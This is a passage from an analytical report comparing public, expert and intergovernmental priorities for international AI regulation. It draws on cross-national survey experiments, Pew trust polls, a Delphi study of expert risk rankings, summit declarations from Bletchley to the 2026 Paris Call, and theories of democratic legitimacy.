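The table gives the effects in percentage points. A minus sign means people preferred the opposite option, and the figure after ± is the 95% margin of error, calculated from the published standard errors.

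| Country | People | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2,066 | 9.3 ± 1.8 | −2.6 ± 1.8 | 4.6 ± 1.6 |
| China | 2,036 | 1.3 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 1.5 | −4.0 ± 1.3 |
| Germany | 2,010 | 21.0 ± 1.4 | 5.7 ± 1.5 | 4.2 ± 1.3 |
| India | 2,060 | 3.0 ± 3.2 | 1.6 ± 3.1 | 5.4 ± 2.8 |
| South Africa | 2,026 | 14.2 ± 3.4 | −3.0 ± 3.5 | 7.0 ± 3.1 |
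| United Kingdom | 2,029 | 22.2 ± 2.4 | 5.2 ± 3.0 | 3.4 ± 2.9 |
| United States | 2,012 | 16.8 ± 1.5 | 2.8 ± 1.5 | 0.4 ± 1.3 |
| All seven | 14,239 | 12.5 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.9 | 2.9 ± 0.8 |

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people in all seven countries prefer safety to innovation. The preference is clear in five of them, but China and India show only a slight preference for safety that could be due to chance. When the proposals differed in aim, British respondents chose safety about 69% of the time, compared with 53% for Indian respondents and 51% for Chinese respondents.

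The combined figures give each country equal weight, but the two countries with the weakest preference for safety have about 1.4 billion people each. Weighting the seven results by population would cut the effect of safety from 12.5 points to about 5, and the effect of international rules from about 3 points to about 1.

Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that economic growth matters more in China and India, which have large AI sectors but are at an earlier stage of development. Optimism about AI may also play a part, at least in China. Across the whole experiment, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, preferred safety more strongly than others did. Fear of AI therefore predicts what people want regulation to achieve better than it predicts whether they want regulation at all, which it does only weakly.

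Government rules were most popular in China. Brazilians slightly preferred rules from technology firms, and South Africans may have too, though their result could be due to chance. Lundgren and Tallberg think people prefer private rules where the state is less able to manage complex technology. Another possible reason, based on their data, is that people generally had more confidence in technology companies than in their government, especially in India and South Africa.

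The preference for government rules may also be less settled than the combined figure suggests. Compared with the first field people considered, it was 4 points stronger in the second and 3 points stronger in the third. The average across all three was only 2.9 points, so people must have had almost no preference in the first. Some may have formed their preference while answering.

International rules had the most support in South Africa and India, and clear support in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans on average had no preference. China and the United States are the two leading AI powers, and people there may think their country has more to lose from sharing control, but two countries are too few to test that explanation.

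The results for India and South Africa are the least certain, because the online panels there contained few people with little schooling. Only about 5% of the Indian respondents (roughly 107 people) and 4% of the South African ones (roughly 77) had no more than lower secondary education. Dynata weighted their answers heavily to make up for this, so some Indian respondents counted as much as 17 average ones.

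Such uneven weights make a sample less precise. A common rule of thumb for estimating the effect is to divide the number of people by one plus the square of the weights' standard deviation. For India that is 2,060 / (1 + 2.39²), or about 307, so the Indian results are about as precise as those from a random sample of 300 people.

In the unweighted data, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both India and China. But the unweighted Indian sample, in which 58% of people have higher education, represents India even less well than the weighted one.

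Many respondents weren't reading carefully. One question told people to ignore what it seemed to ask and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". About 61% did so overall, but only 47% in India. Those who passed had slightly stronger preferences, so inattention probably makes the published effects a little too small.

### Results by field

All 14,239 people considered all three fields. The effects, again in percentage points, were:

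| Field | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 12.1 ± 1.4 | 0.6 ± 1.4 | 2.2 ± 1.4 |
| Policing | 11.8 ± 1.4 | 4.6 ± 1.4 | 1.6 ± 1.4 |
| Warfare | 13.7 ± 1.3 | 3.4 ± 1.4 | 5.0 ± 1.3 |

People favoured safety about equally in each field. For AI at work, they had no clear preference between rules from governments and from firms, though Brazilians and South Africans leaned towards firms. For policing and warfare, they preferred rules from governments, which is unsurprising because governments run police forces and armies.

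The preference for international rules was at least twice as strong for AI in warfare as for AI in the workplace or policing. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute this to the harm that military AI does across borders. Chinese respondents were again an exception and strongly preferred national rules on military AI, while Americans showed no clear preference.

The harms that rank highest in polls are therefore not necessarily the ones for which people most want international rules. Job loss tops many lists of AI worries, but support for international rules on AI in the workplace was modest. Support was strongest for rules on military use, which few polls include as an option.

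The experiment is less informative about catastrophic harms. "AI harms" could mean anything from an unfair dismissal to human extinction, and none of the three fields concerned AI systems that people can no longer control. The closest field was warfare, whose introduction mentioned weapons that operate with limited or no human oversight. Someone who chose an international proposal for warfare might have wanted to prevent a global disaster, or only to make armies follow the laws of war.

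### The combination most people could accept

The three effects can be added together to estimate how popular a whole proposal would be, because Lundgren and Tallberg found little sign that people judge the features differently in combination. A proposal that aims at safety, comes from governments and applies internationally would win the following shares of choices against the other proposals in the experiment:

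| Country | Safety, government, international | Most popular combination |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 65% | The same |
| United Kingdom | 65% | The same |
| United States | 60% | The same |
| South Africa | 59% | Safety, firms, international (62%) |
| Brazil | 56% | Safety, firms, international (58%) |
| India | 55% | The same |
| China | 54% | Safety, government, national (58%) |

In every country, this combination would get more than the 50% that a typical proposal would get, even where people prefer another combination. But the Chinese result is weaker evidence of support for international safety rules than it seems, because the proposal is popular there due to the government's part in it. A national proposal from the government to promote innovation would do better, at 57%.

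Lundgren and Tallberg compare the combination of safety, government and international rules to the European Union's AI Act, and the least popular combination (innovation, firms and national rules) to the current American approach. The comparison is loose because respondents did not judge the AI Act or the American approach by name. A respondent might like the AI Act's features but dislike the law itself because it comes from the EU.

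Opinions were also mild. Average ratings on the seven-point scale ranged only from about 4.5 for the least popular combination to 4.8 for the most popular. Both are above the midpoint of 4, so people tended to support even the proposals they liked least. A government that adopted a less popular version would not necessarily meet much resistance.

Wealthier and better educated people had somewhat different priorities. The effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of these, and the effect of government was 8.6 points larger. The two groups did not clearly differ on international rules.

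### Whom people trust to regulate AI

"Government authorities" and "international level" are abstract, and opinions can change when a pollster names a particular government. In spring 2025, Pew asked 28,333 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively, as Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) gives the results for the three powers, and IT-Online those for people's own countries:

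| Regulator | Median who trust it | Median who do not |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55% | 32% |
| European Union | 53% | 34% |
| United States | 37% | 48% |
| China | 27% | 60% |

Europeans' trust in their own institutions only partly explains the EU's figure. The median was 48% across the 16 countries outside the EU, compared with 54% in the nine member states.

Trust in people's own countries varied widely around the median. Pew Research Center found that 89% of people in India trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 22% in Greece. Americans were divided, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not.

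People can trust their own government to regulate AI and still prefer international rules, since they may trust it to negotiate those rules and enforce them at home. In Pew's survey, Indians had the highest trust in their country's ability to regulate AI, yet in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment they preferred international to national rules. Some of this contrast may come from the samples, since Pew interviewed Indians face to face and Dynata questioned them online for the experiment.

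A preference for government rules also doesn't imply trust in government. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Pew survey of 5,119 adults in which 67% lacked confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively and 59% lacked confidence in companies to use it responsibly. In the experiment, Americans still slightly preferred government rules to rules from firms. They had to choose one or the other, and some probably chose the one they distrusted less. Others may think even a clumsy regulator is better than letting companies judge themselves.

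The 67% is also much higher than the 47% of Americans in Pew's 2025 survey who lacked trust. Different wording may explain part of the gap, as one survey asked about "trust" and the other about "confidence".

Party politics affects trust too. IT-Online reports that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the US to regulate AI in 2025, a few months after Donald Trump returned to office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports the same divide in February 2026, a reversal of the earlier pattern. When Americans say whether they trust the government on AI, many may be judging whoever runs it, in which case their answers could change again after an election.

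### China's rise in middle-income countries

In 2026, Pew asked again whether people trusted China, the United States or the EU to regulate AI. In middle-income countries, China came first, with a median of 43%, ahead of the United States at 35% and the EU at 34%, according to The News International. China was the most trusted of the three in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. (The newspaper says the medians cover seven countries, which may be a slip for 17, the number of middle-income countries in other reports from the same survey.)

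Median trust in China was 27% in 2025 and 43% in 2026, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2025 median covered 25 countries, only nine of them middle-income, and the 2026 median excludes rich countries. Trust probably did rise somewhat, and Pew's Moira Fagan linked the new results to more favourable views of China in many middle-income countries over the past year.

In most of 36 countries, more people now have a favourable view of China than of the United States, according to *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026). In Canada, the share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 57% in 2023 to 33% in 2026, while the share with a favourable view of China rose from 14% to 44%.

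Trust in a country as a regulator of AI seems to depend heavily on what people think of that country in general. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that trust varied with how favourably people viewed the country. In 2026, Bangladesh, Malaysia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem trusted China most on AI. They were also among the places where more people thought China respected its citizens' freedoms than thought the same of the United States. Few of the people Pew interviewed can have compared Chinese and American AI laws, so a war or a trade dispute could change their answers even if neither country changed its AI policy.

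Foreign policy may matter particularly in middle-income countries. Schulman and colleagues report that across 17 such countries, a median of 75% of people thought the United States interferes in other countries' affairs, compared with 45% for China. In South Africa, 64% said China takes account of the interests of countries like theirs, and 42% said so of the United States. But in the Philippines, 81% called the United States a reliable partner, and 42% said this of China.

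China also lacks majority support, since none of the three medians in middle-income countries reaches 50%, though some of the rest will be people with no opinion, who are more common in poorer countries. People may also trust one power more than the other two without wanting it to make the rules. A Malaysian who trusts China most might still prefer an international body in which Malaysia has a vote.

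### Whether support for international rules is cheap

In The Elders' 2024 poll of people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Africa and the United States, 65% supported more international governance of AI. Even if every American had agreed, support in the other four countries would still have averaged about 56%.

The same people supported three other kinds of international action at higher rates than action on AI. In the poll, 77% supported a treaty on pandemics, 75% a United Nations fund for damage from climate change, and 69% total nuclear disarmament. The questions differ too much for an exact ranking, but such high support for all four proposals suggests that some people approve of international cooperation in general, or tend to agree with pollsters.

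The Elders' summary mentions no drawbacks to weigh against better governance, so respondents had little reason to oppose it. Real rules might slow economic growth, raise the price of AI services or let foreign inspectors into a country's data centres. People who approve of international governance in general might reject rules with these effects.

The conjoint experiment supports part of this objection. It included four of The Elders' five countries, where respondents choosing between an international and a national proposal picked the international one about 54% of the time on average. That is well below the poll's 65%, even though choosing an international proposal still required no sacrifice. But the two figures measure different things, because The Elders asked whether people wanted more international governance, while Lundgren and Tallberg made them choose between international and national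 rules. Someone who wants both would count as a supporter in the poll but might choose either option in the experiment.

Some surveys do mention a trade-off, though only in general terms. Before their experiment, Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether people's country should work with others on global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty. Agreement was relatively high in Brazil and India, while Americans' answers were more evenly spread. In the experiment, people who had agreed preferred international AI rules by a sizeable margin, and those who had disagreed had practically no preference. Much of the support for international rules thus comes from people who accept in principle that their country would lose some control. However, they had answered the sovereignty question only minutes earlier and may have wanted to be consistent.

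The Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about cooperation in general. Most of the 36,405 adults it surveyed in 34 countries wanted nations to work together on common threats, even if this meant compromising on some national interests. The survey was not about AI, and "some national interests" is vague enough for people to imagine a compromise that wouldn't affect them.

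The choice between safety and innovation comes closer to a real trade-off. People had just read that AI could bring growth or an advantage in battle, and those who chose safety chose it over a proposal to promote these gains. In five countries, safety led by a clear margin. But nobody told respondents how much growth they would lose, and many may have assumed that a country can have both.

No international study seems to have shown people specific drawbacks of AI rules. A conjoint experiment could add two such features to each proposal, such as the loss of household income and the nationality of the inspectors. Suppose that international rules made a proposal 3 points more popular, as they did on average in the seven countries, and that foreign inspectors made it 5 points less popular. A treaty with foreign inspections would then be less popular than a national law without them. If a focus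 on safety added 12 points, a safety treaty would still be more popular than a national law to promote innovation, though it might not be in China or India.

The wording of the costs would also matter. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that Americans were more likely to think China was ahead in developing AI than the United States. Only 18% of men and 7% of women thought the United States was more advanced. American support for a treaty might therefore fall sharply if respondents were told it would slow American companies, but might not if they were also told it would slow Chinese companies equally.

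## How far experts and international bodies share the public's priorities

Experts and diplomats have more say over international AI rules than the public does, and their priorities overlap only partly with the public's. Job loss ranks first among the public's concerns in many polls but gets little space in the AI declarations governments have signed. Experts worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a few hands, which pollsters seldom ask about directly. Experts and the public both fear false information and the misuse of AI.

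### What 272 experts fear most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) polled 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers between rounds so that they can reconsider their own.

The experts worked from a list of 24 risks, ranging from toxic content and scams to AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert chose the three that concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. These five came out on top:

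| Risk | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 23.5% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 21.6% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The experts agreed much less about what to fear than a reader might assume from a list of the top five risks. Each expert had three choices among 24 risks, so an average of 12.5% of them (3/24) chose each risk, and even the leading risk got only about twice that share. The gap between first and fifth place was at most 14 people.

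Job loss falls under a risk called "increased inequality and decline in employment quality", which didn't make the top five, so no more than 21.6% of experts chose it. Loss of control has no entry of its own. The closest entry, AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones (often called misalignment), didn't make the top five either. But experts who feared losing control of AI could also have chosen dangerous capabilities, which include deception and self-proliferation, or "loss of human agency", which covers handing key decisions to machines. Loss of control might have ranked higher if it had been a single entry.

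The same is true of false information, which is split across three entries. Two of them are in the top five, and between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of those two, depending on how many chose both. At the upper end of that range, false information would easily have ranked first.

Saeri and colleagues also asked experts how severe each risk was, but only for risks the experts said they knew about. The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies did nothing new. Among the five risks they rated most severe, dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) had the highest chances of a catastrophic outcome.

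"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. That threshold is far below extinction, and financial losses alone could meet it. If lost wages count, two million workers losing $50,000 each would reach $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament in which a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people. Its estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

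Job loss looks more serious on this measure than when the experts may name only three concerns. They gave inequality and unemployment an 11% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. For misalignment, the same precautions lowered the figure from about 17% to 9%. The difference between 11% and 9% is small, and job loss can reach the financial threshold more easily, but these experts don't dismiss the public's leading fear.

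Rankings also depended on which experts answered. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when each expert chose three concerns, but 20th in severity among those who knew the subject.

### Where the experts came from

Saeri and colleagues give a region for 211 of the experts:

| Region | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43% |
| Europe | 76 | 36% |
| Asia | 17 | 8% |
| Oceania | 15 | 7% |
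| Middle East | 6 | 3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| Africa | 2 | 1% |
| Other | 1 | less than 1% |

Even if all five African and Latin American experts had changed their answers, no risk's share would have moved by more than about 2 points. The results therefore describe expert opinion in North America and Europe fairly well, but provide almost no evidence of how African or Latin American experts would rank the same risks.

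Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Nearly all the experts surveyed had at least two years' experience working on AI risk. They judged AI users and the general public, who had no part in the ranking, to be the most vulnerable to the 24 risks, and AI developers and governments to be the most responsible for dealing with them.

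It is hard to say how much experts and publics differ, because no one seems to have given both groups the same list of harms. Public First's respondents and the experts both put misuse near the top. But polls of the public rarely include weapons or concentrated power as options. Pew's question about jobs also covers 20 years, while the experts considered only five, so someone who expects mass unemployment in 2040 could reasonably leave it out of a top three for 2030.

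### Summits with more signatories and fewer harms

The first international summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. Only 11 of the countries are in Europe or North America, and the others include Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

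These governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, through deliberate misuse or problems of control. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They also acknowledged risks in daily life, including in housing, employment and health, and called for action on bias and privacy. But they welcomed efforts in "existing fora" to address these problems, and limited the declaration's closing agenda to the most advanced AI. They mentioned employment only as an area where people already use AI, and did not mention job losses.

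At the Seoul summit in 2024, AI companies made safety commitments for their most advanced models. Governments and companies still cited those commitments as groundwork for a new declaration in November 2026.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, focused less on catastrophic risks. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that 58 countries signed the summit's statement, including China and India but not the United States or the United Kingdom. According to Tech.co's *US and UK Fail To Sign AI Safety Declaration*, the signatories promised to address risks to "the integrity of information" and referred to human rights, linguistic diversity and gender equality. In *Paris AI Summit summary*, Knott finds nothing concrete in the statement about AI risks or safety.

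Everyday harms gained little from the shift away from existential risk at the Paris AI Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the opening address dismissed existential risk as science fiction, but that discussion of current harms was "also notably muted". Much of the attention went to investment, including the €109 billion for AI in France that President Emmanuel Macron announced. If talk of extinction had kept everyday harms off the agenda, they should have received more attention in Paris. One summit is weak evidence, though, especially since its hosts had their own reasons to stress growth.

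A still larger group met in New Delhi in February 2026. The AI Impact Summit (2026) declaration lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91 endorsements. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Iran and 12 African countries. Yet almost the only harm mentioned in the declaration is AI's growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. The rest covers access to AI, skills, science, security and economic growth, mostly through voluntary frameworks that participants "take note of".

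The New Delhi text takes some account of people's worries. South Africans in the national survey cared about getting access to AI, and many Chileans thought its benefits would go to the rich and educated. The participants treated this exclusion as an opportunity to spread AI more widely. Similarly, they noted voluntary principles for retraining workers but did not mention that AI might put people out of work.

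Between the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, the number of signatory countries tripled and the list of harms shrank. Large groups may find it easier to agree on benefits than on dangers, since each new signatory can object to a sentence. Many of the countries that joined later may also care more about access. The declarations alone don't show which explanation is right.

### Scientific reports and the United Nations

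Scientific bodies have covered more harms than the summits have. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, whose second edition appeared in 2026. Saeri and colleagues say it covers harms ranging from algorithmic bias to catastrophic loss of control.

The United Nations now has a scientific panel as well. Its 40 members come from every region and serve for three years, independently of any government, institution or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, has seven domains:

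- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, personal autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The UN panel's two co-chairs stress different dangers. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, as saying that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, said that the forces driving AI forward "are not the forces that will deliver its benefits". Euronews' headline, *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026), mentions both loss of control and inequality.

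The report was meant to inform the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) lists governments, technology companies, academics and civil society among the participants. A second dialogue will follow in New York in May 2027. The UN thus offers poorer countries a regular place in the discussion, but attending a two-day meeting gives them little control over what AI companies do.

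### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which again concentrates on severe risks. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories, which were six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The list was still open, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also included Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It listed nine companies because the Japanese firm Sakana AI was no longer included.

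The signatories agreed to focus on misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from AI's growing autonomy, "including loss of control". Developers promised to build ways to shut down their models, and everyone agreed to work on sharing warnings of serious incidents. The text does not mention jobs, privacy, discrimination or false information.

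These promises are more specific than anything in the New Delhi text, but they bind few of the most important countries and companies. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and that the text contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, the French campaign group, said the text was too weak.

### The priorities compared

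The comparison below uses Bletchley, New Delhi and the Paris Call, the three declarations whose contents differ most. The public's column combines polls that asked different questions, so it shows only roughly where each harm ranks. "Top five" is based on the experts' choices of three concerns.

| Harm | The public | Experts in the Delphi study | International declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Leads many lists | Outside the top five | New Delhi has retraining only |
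| False information | Leads in American polls, common elsewhere | Two entries in the top five | Bletchley |
| Privacy loss | High in some polls, often not an option | Outside the top five, though surveillance is part of the third-placed risk | Bletchley |
| Fraud | Seldom a separate option, but South Africans raised it | Outside the top five | None by name |
| Misuse for cyberattacks or weapons | "Misuse by bad actors" is a leading fear in 15 countries | First | Bletchley (cybersecurity and biotechnology), Paris Call |
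| Military use by states | Seldom an option | Partly covered by the first-placed risk | None |
| Loss of control | A leading fear in 15 countries, lower in the United States | Spread over several entries, one in the top five | Bletchley, Paris Call |
| Concentrated power | Seldom an option | Second | None directly, though Bletchley and New Delhi cover access to AI |
| Environmental damage | Seldom ranked with other harms | Outside the top five | New Delhi |

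The public and the experts agree more clearly on false information than on any other harm, but the newest declaration doesn't mention it. Fraud ranks lowest, with few people giving it priority in any column. That may be because many governments already treat fraud as ordinary crime, or because pollsters and diplomats both tend to classify it as misuse.

None of the three declarations directly addresses concentrated power, the experts' second choice. Governments and companies that lead in AI have little reason to describe their own power as a risk. The public may share the experts' concern, since more people told Pew that AI would widen the gap between rich and poor than that it would narrow it. But worrying about unequal incomes is not quite the same as worrying about who controls AI.

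### Whether the agenda reflects Western fears

Critics often say that international AI safety work turns the fears of rich Western countries into rules for everyone. The membership of some groups supports this criticism. Of the Delphi experts whose region is known, 79% were from North America or Europe, as are all nine companies on the Dutch government's list. The same person can also be involved in several efforts. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and his organisation LawZero supports the Paris Call.

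It is hard to call the warnings purely Western, because most of the countries at Bletchley were outside Europe and North America, and they accepted a text about misuse and loss of control. This doesn't prove that Kenya or Indonesia would have chosen the same subjects, since a country can sign a text without having much say in what it covers.

The harms covered by the Paris Call are a poor match for what Western publics fear. A declaration based on American polls would start with false information and job losses, neither of which the Paris Call covers. Loss of control, which it does cover, seems to rank higher across the 15 countries Public First surveyed than in the United States. The Paris Call is closer to the priorities of AI specialists than to those of any public. Most of the specialists whose views researchers have collected are Western, so the criticism that the agenda is Western is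 partly right about who sets it, but the agenda does not reflect the fears of Western publics.

Defenders of the safety agenda reply that it has widened since Bletchley, and the UN panel's seven domains are good evidence for this. So is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign launched at the UN General Assembly, which lists engineered pandemics alongside mass unemployment and human rights violations. But the Paris Call shows that the agenda has also narrowed again in places. Work on AI is now split between large meetings that cover many subjects but produce few firm commitments, and smaller groups that make firmer commitments on a few severe risks. Poorer countries take part mainly in the large meetings, although Sierra Leone signed the Paris Call.

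### Harms that other bodies may handle

Governments may leave a harm out of a safety declaration because they are leaving it to an organisation that knows more about it, not because they are ignoring it. The Bletchley governments did this when they pointed to existing forums. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for work. Many countries have authorities that enforce privacy law, and police forces and banks deal with fraud. Repeating their work in every AI declaration would make the texts longer without protecting anyone better.

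This division of labour works only if the other body can act on the cause of the harm. If a California company's model leads to layoffs at call centres in Manila, the Philippine labour ministry can pay for retraining and enforce the rules on dismissal, but it can't control how quickly the company releases its next model. Privacy is much easier to handle separately in countries with a well-funded regulator.

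Military use is the clearest test of whether international bodies share the public's priorities. None of the three declarations mentions how armies use AI, even though Lundgren and Tallberg found that people preferred international rules more strongly for warfare than for work or policing. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few military powers can block a ban that most of the others want. Those talks, as well as the AI summits, are needed to judge whether international bodies take this fear seriously.

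## What the differences mean for the legitimacy and design of international rules

UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026 by warning of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to United Nations in Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. Consent is hard to obtain when publics fear different things, because some would want a treaty to put loss of control first and others would want it to put jobs first. But a treaty can also be legitimate in ways other than matching the polls.

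### A say, a fair procedure and good results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, in *Governing in Europe* (1999), distinguished between legitimacy that comes from giving people a say ("input") and legitimacy that comes from solving their common problems ("output"). He thought the European Union had to rely mainly on output. People who lose a vote accept the result more readily if they feel part of the same community as the winners, and Europeans didn't feel this strongly enough. This sense of community is weaker still worldwide, so the losers of a global referendum on AI might not feel bound by the result.

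In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added "throughput", the process between input and output. It covers whether decision-makers work competently and openly, answer for what they do, and listen to the people affected. She argued that more input can partly make up for poor output, and the reverse, while good procedure can't replace either and bad procedure can ruin both. People might reject a treaty that diplomats and AI companies drafted in secret, even if they liked what was in it.

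Neither Scharpf nor Schmidt settles who should have a say. Robert Goodin addressed this in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group can't begin by voting on who belongs to it, because someone must first decide who may vote. A common answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. But who is affected depends on what the group decides, so Goodin concluded that everyone whom any possible decision might affect should have a vote. This would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Because that is impractical, he also considered alternatives, such as making states compensate outsiders harmed by their decisions.

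Goodin's principle gives different results for different AI harms. A Nigerian law on how warehouses use software to set shifts mostly affects people in Nigeria. An AI system that escaped human control in California could kill people anywhere, so a farmer in Malawi who has never heard of AI has as strong a claim to a say as a Californian. Under this principle, the case for giving people everywhere a say is therefore strongest for catastrophic harms, which publics seldom rank first.

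### Whether public rankings should guide the rules

One argument for following public priorities is practical. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, and that such rules last longer. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, add that people may resist even technically sound rules if they distrust the institution in charge. Another argument is that choosing whether to assign scarce inspectors to scams or to dangerous models is partly a value judgment, on which engineers have no special authority. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) therefore asked the UN to read expert submissions alongside evidence on public attitudes.

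These are good reasons to listen to the public, but they don't show that negotiators should copy a poll's ranking of harms. Many people know too little about AI for their ranking to mean much. In 2025, only 46% of Indians and 48% of Kenyans told Pew Research Center that they had heard or read even a little about AI.

People can judge what AI does to them without knowing how it works. If a bank uses software to refuse a farmer a loan, she can say whether the bank should have to explain why. This argument is weaker for the risk of losing control of AI, because the likelihood of that depends on technical facts that even specialists dispute.

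The public's answers also vary with the question format, and Lundgren and Tallberg expect preferences to change as people experience AI's effects. They compare AI to nuclear power, where major accidents have changed what people want from regulators. A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate could therefore reflect outdated public fears.

Some survey answers change little over time. The share of Americans concerned that AI might end the human race was almost the same in 2023 and in April 2026. Negotiators could rely on findings that stay consistent across years and question formats, and schedule regular reviews for the rest.

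A deeper objection is that people's intuitions about rare disasters are unreliable. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic summarised research in which people rated the dangers of different activities and technologies. Experts' ratings closely followed annual deaths, while other people's depended more on how unfamiliar the danger was and how much they dreaded it. Dread was strongest for dangers that seemed uncontrollable, involuntary and potentially catastrophic. American college students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th.

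The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that strong emotion makes people attend to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a risk. The typical answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | At a 1% chance | At a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
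| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The chance of a shock rose 99-fold, but the amount people would pay to avoid it rose by less than half.

Intuitions about the risk of extinction from AI could err in either direction. A vivid film might make people treat extinction as almost certain, while the lack of any remembered case might lead them to treat a small chance as zero. Rounding a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people down to zero ignores 80 million expected deaths.

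Slovic replied that there is "wisdom as well as error in public attitudes and perceptions". People who dread nuclear accidents may care about things that annual death counts leave out, such as whether the victims chose the risk and whether society could recover. Sunstein disagreed in *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of Slovic's work. He thought much of the gap between experts and the public came from people getting the facts wrong rather than from different values.

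To the extent that both are right, specialists could estimate how likely a loss of control is, and the public could help decide how much more an irreversible disaster should count than a recoverable one. But AI specialists have no annual death figures for a loss of control. Since they too are judging something without precedent, they would need to publish their reasoning and let others challenge it.

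Finally, governments have a duty to prevent harms that few people foresee. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Hardly anyone would have listed this among their fears the year before, and a government that waited for it to become the public's top concern would have acted late. Polls also leave out young children and people not yet born, who have the most years of life to lose.

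This duty justifies acting on evidence before the public demands it, but not shutting the public out. A government could cite a hidden danger from AI to excuse censorship or protect a favoured company. Publishing the evidence would make this harder, and so would emergency powers that expire unless a parliament renews them.

### How weighting changes what "the world" fears

Even negotiators who wanted to follow world opinion would have to decide how to add it up. In Pew's 2025 survey, 50% of Americans, 50% of Italians and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI. If each country counts equally, the average is:

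(50 + 50 + 19) / 3 = 39.7%

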